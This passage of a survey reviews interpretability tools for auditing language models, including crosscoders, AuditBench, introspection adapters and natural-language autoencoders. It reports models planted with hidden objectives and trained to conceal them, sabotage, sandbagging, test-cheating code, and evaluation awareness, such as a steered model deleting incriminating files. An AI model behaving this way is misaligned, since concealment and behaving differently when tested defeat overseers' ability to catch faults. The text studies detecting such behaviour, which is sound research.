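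Fifty prompts is also a small number. Kempf and colleagues used 1,000 when they detected Qwen's harmful advice from its answers alone. Still, activation differences have a real advantage with 20 of the 33 organisms. These had learned false facts about subjects that general prompts would seldom bring up, such as baking temperatures or a vote on abortion in Kansas.

The team suspected that the traces came from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the corresponding component from the original model. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested, but improved predictions on unrelated text in two of them.

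Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, even at one unrelated document for every ten relevant ones. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Mixing also made the smallest Llama model learn the false facts less well, which may partly explain its weaker traces.

### A crosscoder for small changes

Crosscoders' bias towards shared concepts is a particular problem with narrow fine-tuning, because the changes are small and add little to the reconstruction error. Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem and colleagues presented in March 2026, makes the change itself one of the things that the dictionary has to reconstruct. It designates 20% of the latents as shared and reserves the rest for differences, then adds this term to the loss:

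L_Δ = ‖(x_fine-tuned − x_original) − (D_fine-tuned − D_original) z_Δ‖²

The list z_Δ contains only the non-shared latents. Shared latents can't reduce this term, however well they reconstruct the two activations, so the non-shared latents have to predict the difference. The researchers gave the term a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights harmed the overall reconstruction.

They also trained the dictionary on text that brings out the difference between the models. They had each model answer 100,000 prompts, then ran all the answers through both models. By default, the training data also included the fine-tuning dataset, which an outside auditor may not have. Leaving that dataset out made no qualitative difference in the two settings they checked.

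They tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms of the same four kinds that Minder and colleagues had used. For each organism, they examined the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms. A method succeeded if it recovered a latent that influenced the trained behaviour when used for steering and was most active on matching text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' design, which designates some latents as shared, succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five.

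Ten out of ten is a clear improvement over those crosscoders, but judging success required knowing what each model had learned. The comparison also left out Jiralerspong and Bricken's partitioned dictionary, which also reserves latents for differences. The ablations varied the fine-tuning data and dictionary size, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the new loss term.

A method this sensitive to differences might also report some that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues ran it on two identical copies of a Llama model. The relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent stood out. A harder test would compare a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy, which would differ from the original but have no misbehaviour to find.

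For the comparison with the Activation Difference Lens, GPT-5.2 received each latent's five most activating texts and two steered answers, and had to infer the training objective without being told the topic. On the same five-point scale, Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the Lens on false facts and emergent misalignment. Both got perfect scores on the secret-word game, and the Lens did better on the model fine-tuned to prefer cats. The comparison is approximate because the team used the Lens's best published scores instead of rerunning it. The phrase "substantially outperforming baselines" in a conference abstract of the work refers to Delta-Crosscoder's lead over the other crosscoders, not over the Lens.

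The agent using the Lens identified the general topic in 82% of cases without questioning the model. This weakens Kassem and colleagues' argument that Delta-Crosscoder is more efficient because it doesn't need an agent to ask questions. The Lens also averages activations at 50,000 token positions per model, whereas Delta-Crosscoder trained on about 200 million tokens for each comparison. The extra computation produced no measurable gain in identifying the topic of a narrow fine-tune.

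The dictionary separated changes that an average difference would blend together. In the emergently misaligned models, one latent controlled harmful answers and another controlled refusals. Steering against the refusal latent made the model comply with harmful requests, while steering towards it made the model refuse even harmless ones. A developer who already knew that a fine-tune had gone wrong could use the dictionary to see that it had affected two mechanisms.

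### From narrow to ordinary training

Developers usually train released models on varied data, which appears to leave much weaker traces. Minder and colleagues found little or nothing when they applied the Lens to ordinary chat training, and partial traces when they applied it to models adapted to a broader specialist domain. They also compared a base model with a chat model that had later been trained on false facts, so the difference included all of the chat training. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before, because the narrow training dominated the difference.

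High scores on narrow fine-tunes are therefore poor evidence that a method would find a problem introduced by ordinary training. This applies to the Lens and to Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes, and it calls for caution about AuditBench, a set of narrowly trained models with planted behaviours. Wang and colleagues made a similar point about their own study, in which the fine-tuning was brief and the misbehaviour was already known, easy to elicit and easy to grade.

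Dictionaries may have more of an advantage when training is broad, since crosscoders captured some effects of chat training in Gemma. But the Lens may have failed on chat training because it used the first few tokens of random text, not the template tokens that matter so much in a chat model.

The OpenAI mixtures are somewhat closer to a realistic accident, since a developer could easily miss that 5% of the advice in a dataset is wrong. Latent 10 responded at that level. But the team already knew which latent to watch because they had identified it in models trained entirely on bad data, and every example in the mixtures still came from one subject. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers and code, some versions gave misaligned answers while latent 10 stayed largely inactive, so an alarm based on it would have missed them. Those versions were often incoherent too, and Wang and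 colleagues think the cause was probably different.

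## Auditing models with planted hidden behaviours

Someone who audits a new model doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. Most researchers who tested dictionaries on narrow fine-tunes already knew what was wrong with the model, which made it easier to recognise a relevant latent. An auditing game removes that advantage. One team plants a flaw in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it.

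### The 2025 game and its training data

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams of people looked for a flaw planted in a language model. The flaw was a hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models. Developers train reward models to predict how people would rate a chat model's answers, because people can't rate every answer it gives during training. These predictions contain systematic errors, which the chat model can learn to exploit. To plant the flaw, the researchers trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 fictional errors, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs there. They then trained it to exploit such errors and to conceal that this was its objective.

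*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The interpretability audit used an SAE trained partly on the synthetic documents, which gave it a good chance of learning latents for the relevant concepts.

Semantic search, a much simpler tool, also worked. It returns the passages in a collection whose meaning is closest to a query, even if they share no words with it. An auditor who notices chocolate in a soup recipe can search the model's training data for chocolate and may find a document that explains the whole scheme. Marks later described semantic search as a good baseline in the game. Marks took this mainly as a lesson about interpretability as a whole, not SAEs in particular, because training data had turned out to be easier to understand without looking inside the model than the team had realised.

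That lesson holds for developers, who have the training data, but outside auditors often lack it. The search also benefited from how the researchers planted the flaw, because the training data included documents that spelled out the objective. The SAE had the same advantage, since it was trained on those documents too. If a model learned to exploit its reward model through reinforcement learning alone, its training data might contain no such documents.

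Marks also estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering problems that nobody anticipated, the ability that an auditing game tests. Marks expected more value from cases where no available data separates a good mechanism from a bad one. For example, a model that states what it believes and a model that states what the user believes give the same answer whenever the two beliefs agree. Another researcher in the exchange doubted that this problem would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into creating the missing data as into interpretability.

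### Automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language-model agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can run it repeatedly with different tools. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presented an agent that played the 2025 game by chatting with the model, analysing its training data and using interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it.

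The agent uncovered the hidden objective in 13% of single runs. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had an outer agent pool their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

The outer agent probably overlooked some correct answers. Boyer (2025) writes, in reading-group notes of the same title, that the agent began with ten randomly chosen reports. If each report independently had a 13% chance of being right, at least one of the ten would be right 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75% of the time.

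Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning the auditing game. Boyer reports more specifically that the agent seemed to need one or the other. If either is enough, a developer with the training data can use semantic search without building a dictionary. Boyer also notes that the agent did far worse when the interpretability tools used all three of the model's training datasets, so the tools' value depended on how the researchers set them up. Anthropic warned that the results might be unrepresentative because it had developed and tested the agent on the same game.

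### A latent that linked the biases

Anthropic's model was not public. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a public version built from Llama 3.3 70B and the same synthetic documents. After the researchers trained it to conceal its objective, automated questioning almost never got it to confess, even when the questioner knew the objective.

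Two other black-box techniques also failed. One had the model write the user's next message, and the other had it continue a third-person description of the assistant's strange behaviour. On Anthropic's original model, the techniques had revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples.

The team then used a public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B that Goodfire had trained on ordinary chats. For each latent, they summed its activity at the token that introduces the assistant's answer, across all the prompts in one of the model's training sets. They examined the 20 latents with the highest totals and found latent 30277 particularly interesting.

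In the model's answers, latent 30277 was active where the model exploited a bias, such as by giving a country's population in brackets, writing numbers with needless decimal places, recommending films or encouraging people to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents, where they described the biases or mentioned the fictional Oxford study credited with discovering them. The biased behaviours have little in common on the surface, so the shared latent is reasonable evidence that the model had connected them internally.

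An auditor who didn't know the hidden objective might still have passed over latent 30277. In the original Llama, the latent has several meanings and responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, but also to text about machine learning. A label based on that text would not suggest a hidden objective. The team did not run an auditing game, and they say they don't know whether finding the latent would have led auditors to the objective.

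In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found more of the individual biases without using a dictionary. They trained several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes any of these versions describe its own behaviour when asked. The adapter also works on models not used in its training. Over 100 general questions, the replicated model reported 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter, compared with 2 without it.

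The adapter revealed many of the model's hidden behaviours, but none of the model's outputs stated that it was optimising for reward-model scores. Latent 30277 suggested that the behaviours had a common cause but did not identify it. An auditor with both the adapter and the latent might have worked out the objective, but neither experiment tested this.

### AuditBench's 56 models

Testing a tool on one model can't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Others, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular contexts.

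The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained the others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the behaviour appeared. They then gave every model either weaker or stronger training that made it less likely to confess.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model and set that model's instructions, and in most settings it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a language-model judge decided any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each of the 56 models, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

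The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs (about 318 of 896) with chat alone and in 58.0% (about 520) with the best tool.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, one input at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
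| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box. Text completion gives the target model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. User sampling has the target write a message from the user, and prefilling forces its answer to begin with chosen words. In the batched versions, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, ran the target on all of them and returned the results to the investigator agent. Without batching, the agent had to write each input itself, and the same techniques did no better than chat.

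SAEs provided little benefit on any of the four types of model. The strongest white-box tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and steering based on prefilled confessions. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

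The black-box tools' lead also came mostly from models trained on documents. Batched text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two types of document-trained model. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that text completion suits document-trained models because it presents text in the same format. A real model with an unintended objective may never have read a document describing that objective, and text completion would then lose much of its advantage.

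But results on the harder models don't support using SAEs either. When the researchers combined training on conversations with the stronger training against confession, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve made the agent worse.

The scoring rule also inflates the absolute success rates, because the agent could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. In a real audit, someone would have to investigate all ten, and the agent might make just as many guesses about a model with no hidden behaviour. The comparison between tools is less affected, since every setting used the same rule.

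### An opinion about AI regulation

The most favourable result for SAEs concerns a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The researchers trained it on documents and gave it the weaker training against confession. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, because only questions that mention legislation bring it out.

For the SAE setting, the researchers ran the model on 50 general prompts that an investigator might use to ask about its goals. They recorded activations at layer 50 and used the Goodfire SAE to list the 50 most active latents at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed latents that concerned only grammar or other low-level features, then scored how well the remaining latents at each token fitted a common theme. The researchers discarded tokens that scored below 0.4.

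The filtered list included groups of latents labelled "AI governance and oversight", "regulatory frameworks" and "AI safety policy", according to an earlier summary of the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues. These labels did not reveal the model's opinion, but they led the agent to question the model about AI policy until it found that the model opposed regulation of AI in particular. With the SAE, the agent identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs.

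If the SAE had made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would appear in only about one in 130 comparisons. But the researchers could choose their example from 56 models, so the count alone is weak evidence. The labels make the evidence more convincing because they show how the SAE could have helped.

It is less clear why those latents were active. An ordinary model might also activate latents about AI oversight when someone asks it about its goals, and the tool didn't compare the target with the original Llama. The agent resolved this uncertainty by asking follow-up questions, much as the held-out tests did for hypotheses about text. The example may overstate how well the tool works on a new model, because this model was one of 12 that the researchers used to tune their tools, including the SAE's 0.4 threshold.

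Other tools did better on the same model:

| Tool | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Prefilling, in batches | 15 |
| Text completion, in batches | 15 |

The SAE revealed something real that chat alone usually did not, but two black-box tools revealed it almost every time. Sheshadri and colleagues say that SAEs were not uniquely effective here.

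None of the white-box tools helped the agent find another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely exposed this because the agent had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. Batched user sampling gave it a reason by having the model write users' messages, in which the model invented users who worked there. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version, both with the weaker training against confession.

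### Why good evidence often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to develop their tools without running a full audit each time, so they gave a tool's output directly to a language model. The model either had to guess the hidden behaviour or was told the behaviour and had to judge whether the output was good evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

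Agents often underused good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents with the ordinary version succeeded only about 15% of the time on the behaviours that the batched version reliably revealed in document-trained models. Agents with prefilling often made the model begin with words it would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing.

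Other tools distracted the agent. Steering towards honesty often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated these instead of the real one. The Petri transcripts came from Petri's default scenarios, most of which give the model a chance to commit sabotage. Agents that read summaries of these transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but identified concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 for chat alone.

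The remaining reason, which matters most for SAEs, is that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results and presenting it as a complete solution. The SAE identified a directly relevant latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never gave the model an impossible problem to solve.

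This example complicates Peng and colleagues' case for using SAEs to discover unknowns. They could tolerate unreliable latents because a later test would reject false hypotheses. In an audit, though, the latents provide clues that the investigator still has to turn into a testable hypothesis. A label like "regulatory frameworks" leads naturally to questions about regulation, but a label about programming formats doesn't suggest cheating.

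Black-box evidence had the same problem. Petri's summaries described one model's steadily rising enthusiasm, but agents interpreted it as flattery and missed the planted behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind audit of five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them trained to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to evade the audit. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and the summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. But the overall report and the average scores exposed only one saboteur. A person who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly classified all five models within two hours.

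A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents makes this kind of loss more likely, because someone has to filter and summarise its output before an investigator can use it. Sheshadri and colleagues needed several rounds of filtering to make their SAE tool usable. They say the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger agent might well have thought of the impossible programming problem. But it would also ask better questions in ordinary chat, so the SAE's advantage over chat might not grow.

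### Whether a generic SAE was a fair test

Sheshadri and colleagues did not train a dictionary on any of the 56 models. The Goodfire SAE describes the original Llama's activations, so it can't contain a latent for a concept that fine-tuning created. This is not always a serious problem, because an existing latent may be active in a way that matches the new behaviour. This happened with latent 30277, which came from the same SAE, and with OpenAI's latent 10, which came from a dictionary trained on a base model.

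OpenAI's researchers compared each latent's activity before and after fine-tuning. The AuditBench tool ranked latents only by their activity in the fine-tuned model, so latents that are always active could rank above those that fine-tuning had changed. An auditor with access to the original model could have compared latent activity in both models, or subtracted one model's activations from the other's, as Minder and colleagues did.

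The tool was also limited to one fixed analysis of the same 50 prompts, so an agent that suspected a model of cheating could not submit a programming problem and see which latents it activated. But activation oracles also worked from 50 general prompts, at a different layer, and still found the opinion on regulation in 14 of 16 runs, so the fixed prompts can't fully explain the SAE's weaker result.

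Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, tested a dictionary designed for audits. They first trained a shared dictionary, the atlas, on four models from different developers. To audit a fifth model, they ran the same text through all five, used the atlas to predict as much of the fifth model's activation as possible, and subtracted the prediction:

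r = h − Dz

Here h is the fifth model's activation, z is the list of atlas latents computed from the other four models, and D is a matrix fitted to the fifth model. They then trained a separate SAE on the remainder r. Since r excludes anything that the atlas can predict from the other models, the new SAE can represent mainly what is unusual about the fifth.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, including promoting a fictional dessert brand and advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The SAE trained on the remainder ranked the planted objective's latent first in all six runs, three on each model. Intervening on that latent stopped the planted behaviour completely, while matched controls were unaffected.

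On Mistral, Wu and Che also trained an ordinary SAE on the target model and a crosscoder on a pair of models, but neither ranked the planted objective first. Training a dictionary on the target model was therefore not enough, which suggests that AuditBench's generic SAE was only part of the problem. The improvement seems to come from subtracting what other models already represent.

However, the subtraction left behind much ordinary information that the atlas had failed to predict. The atlas left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% of the variance in Qwen's unexplained, compared with 31% to 53% for the models on which Wu and Che had trained it. The result also concerns whether the right latent comes top of a list, whereas AuditBench measures whether an investigator reaches the right conclusion. A better list would help with noise but might not have helped the agent that saw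 the latent for programming formats.

Less compute-intensive ways to use the original model have also done well on AuditBench. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix of differences. This method uses no dictionary and improved substantially on earlier methods on document-trained models.

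*AuditBench* shows that an off-the-shelf SAE with fixed prompts and no reference model adds little to an automated audit, but not what a dictionary built for the purpose would add. One commenter on a forum post about the paper still considered the results a significant setback for using interpretability in audits, because white-box tools mostly did no better than black-box ones. They should have had an advantage, since the models had been trained not to confess under black-box questioning. Another commenter agreed that current methods had done poorly but thought that much better white-box methods might exist, because researchers had explored only a small part of the possibilities.

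Introspection adapters are a white-box method, since they require access to the model's weights. On an earlier version of AuditBench, Shenoy and colleagues found that an agent with an adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. The adapter also produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. Like a dictionary, an adapter takes a lot of work to build, because researchers first have to train hundreds of models with known behaviours. They can then reuse it on other models fine-tuned from the same original.

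An adapter's reports also need checking. Shenoy and colleagues tested for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. An adapter reported something like it in 33.0% of responses from two models that did sandbag and in 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that did not. But the reports are in plain language, so an agent can test them without first working out what a latent means.

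## Reading the internals of released models

A developer testing a model before release has no planted flaw to look for, and the model may behave better in tests than in real use. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In many alignment tests, the model wrote that the scenario looked like a test, and it rarely took a misaligned action when it did so. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

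The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a search for cases where the model recognized a test without saying so. Ignoring every answer that mentioned a test would work only if the model always mentioned its suspicion.

### Latents that grew during training

Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot, a copy of the model saved during post-training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. The team checked that the SAE worked about as well on other snapshots, then ran an early snapshot and the final model on several sets of test scenarios. They ranked latents by how much their average activity per token had increased, as OpenAI's team did to find the toxic persona latent.

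Four latents stood out, and the table gives each one's rank wherever it was among the ten largest increases. The honeypots are synthetic scenarios designed to elicit harmful behavior from the model.

| Latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
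| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

The honeypot ranks are the most informative because Anthropic measured activity only on the prompts in that set. On the other sets it also included the model's answers, so a latent's activity could have risen just because the model talked more about tests.

Someone still had to pick these four latents out of the rankings. The top tens also contained latents for colons in data files and fragments of words, and the top-ranked latent for financial crimes was one for sexual role-play. The latents that became less active on the honeypot tests included one for mystical, often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs. Those decreases suggested that some of the model's improvement was genuine.

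### Suppressing the recognition

To test whether evaluation awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic steered the model away from 14 directions. Ten were SAE latents: the four above and six others for subjects such as fantasy, dreams and tests from God. The remaining four did not require a dictionary and, like persona vectors, came from subtracting activations on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

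Without steering, the model mentioned a test in over 80% of 100 honeypot scenarios and never took a misaligned action. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Some directions had no effect on misaligned actions, but most of the others raised the rate to 1–5%, with a maximum of 8–9%. Steering ten random latents with equal strength produced no misaligned actions, so the increase was not just the result of disturbing the model. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher rate, about 11%.

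In 50 research sabotage scenarios, steering raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4, but in the financial crimes scenarios the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for part, but not all, of the model's apparent improvement on some tests.

In one scenario, the model played a company's assistant that had committed misconduct, which an upcoming compliance scan might reveal. Normally the model refused to delete the incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from a "testing" direction, it deleted them. Its usual refusal may therefore have depended partly on an unstated recognition that it was being tested. But the steered model also skipped its usual reasoning about the deletion, so the steering may simply have impaired its judgement.

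The team also checked whether the four latents mattered without steering, using 1,000 answers from the earlier snapshot. Among answers that did not mention a test, the latents' activity predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance.

Much of this investigation did not depend on the SAE. The model mentioned tests so often that evaluation awareness was an obvious hypothesis, and the direction that led to the deleted files came from a pair of prompts. In longer automated audits, steering away from the "fake or suspicious content" latent caused several kinds of misbehaviour. Steering away from the direction for fictional scenarios, which also came from a pair of prompts, did too.

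Anthropic used another method without a dictionary, logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for the next token:

amplified score = new + α(new − old)

If the new model gives a token a score of 3 and the old one gives it 2, setting α to 1 produces a score of 4. Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 made mentions of tests more frequent and often earlier, so this method pointed to the same change. The SAE mainly contributed a direction that nobody had to specify in advance. The latent for fake content had increased most on two sets of scenarios, and suppressing it changed the model's behaviour.

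### SAEs in the 2026 assessments

Anthropic kept using SAEs in its 2026 assessments. For Claude Opus 4.6, it used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents, according to *Circuits Updates* (2026). It published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on that model, lists latents for security bypasses, strategic manipulation and guilt over wrongdoing. To find which latents mattered for a given answer, Anthropic used gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if a latent became slightly more active.

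In the usual procedure, as Anthropic described it in June 2026, researchers start with a transcript in which the model did something worrying. They look for important latents in that transcript, then use them to monitor other transcripts or to build an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced which others. Used this way, the SAE helps explain behaviour that somebody has already noticed. The comparison of snapshots for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was closer to an open-ended search.

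Reading the latents takes a lot of work. If 100 latents are active at each token, a 500-token answer produces 50,000 activations to interpret, and many of those latents concern syntax or particular words. The turn-averaged SAE, an experimental alternative, first averages the activations over a whole message, which would leave 100 to interpret in this example.

Der, Kamath and Thompson compared a turn-averaged SAE with an ordinary one on a small Qwen model that had wrongly given 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's most active latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language-model judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a full description of a message 77% of the time. They were worse for identifying the message among ten, with 74% accuracy compared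 with 95% for the ordinary latents, because they lose specific words.

### Tools that describe activations in words

An SAE can only describe an activation as a combination of latents from a fixed list, while two newer tools describe it in ordinary language.

One is the activation oracle, which Sheshadri and colleagues also gave to their auditing agent. It receives another model's activation in place of a word and answers a question about it, such as what language the text is in. Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answer, which limits the training data to properties they can establish in advance. For example, they can instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record an activation from later in the conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about how the assistant will behave.

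The question put to an oracle can also prompt it to guess. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by as much as 10%. In a test with a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

Their own tool, the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), doesn't need known answers. Like an SAE, it learns by compressing activations and rebuilding them, but the compressed form is a short text. It has two modules, both based on the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z. The activation reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ. Training tries to minimise the average of

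‖h − ĥ‖²

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the team first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many snippets of text. They then trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

In each round of the main training, the verbalizer describes a batch of activations, and the reconstructor estimates each activation from its description. Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to reduce the error, while reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). If one description leads to the estimate (0.8, 0.6) and another to (1, 0), the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.80, so training favours the first description. A penalty helps keep the descriptions readable. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the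 variance in the activations, up from 30% to 40% after the initial summaries.

This loss rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true, and NLAs often report details that are not in the text. One NLA, given a passage on Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

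Researchers used NLAs in the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA showed Russian-related content well before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. In another case, the model reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The researchers checked this hypothesis with an attribution graph built from SAE latents, which supported it.

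Evaluation awareness has remained a concern in later models. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 by applying an NLA to 50 random tokens per transcript and counting the transcript if any description referred to a test. This method flagged 4% of real coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. The measure fell when the team made prompts more realistic, as expected if it tracks recognition. It also missed cases, giving a lower figure on the blackmail test than a simple count of the model's own remarks about being tested.

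An NLA also helped an automated auditor find the planted objective from the 2025 auditing game without access to the training data, while an SAE did not reliably help. But an NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so SAEs and linear probes remain more practical for monitoring at scale.

### CHIVE's test on ordinary behaviour

These case studies don't show how much a tool adds to reading the transcript. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly. All four authors had helped develop activation oracles and three had worked on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

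A good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict when it will change. The team's system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), generates cases to test this. It begins with 4,714 prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and samples 30 answers to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, and the question stays fixed after that.

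An investigating agent then edits the prompt, samples 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. It runs about 10 to 15 experiments per behaviour. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies the fixed question to every answer. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the team keeps only the well-supported investigations. Each investigation costs about $1.90 in Claude Opus fees.

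One investigation concerned the open model Gemma 3 27B, which had to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly described the upper limit in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", it occurred in 57% of answers. When the original function was shown on its own, it occurred in 93%. The main cause was therefore the misleading names rather than the surrounding program.

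The team used the experiments to write claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, which excluded borderline cases. The false claims were plausible, because the agent had thought them worth testing. After removing vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that did not replicate, the team had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

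A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also use one interpretability tool up to five times. With the activation oracle, it asked a question about a chosen part of the transcript. With the NLA or the SAE, it picked up to 32 tokens per use and received either a description of each activation or the labels of the 15 most active latents. The predictor could not edit the prompt or steer Gemma, since that would have amounted to running the experiment. The scores are AUROCs:

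| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

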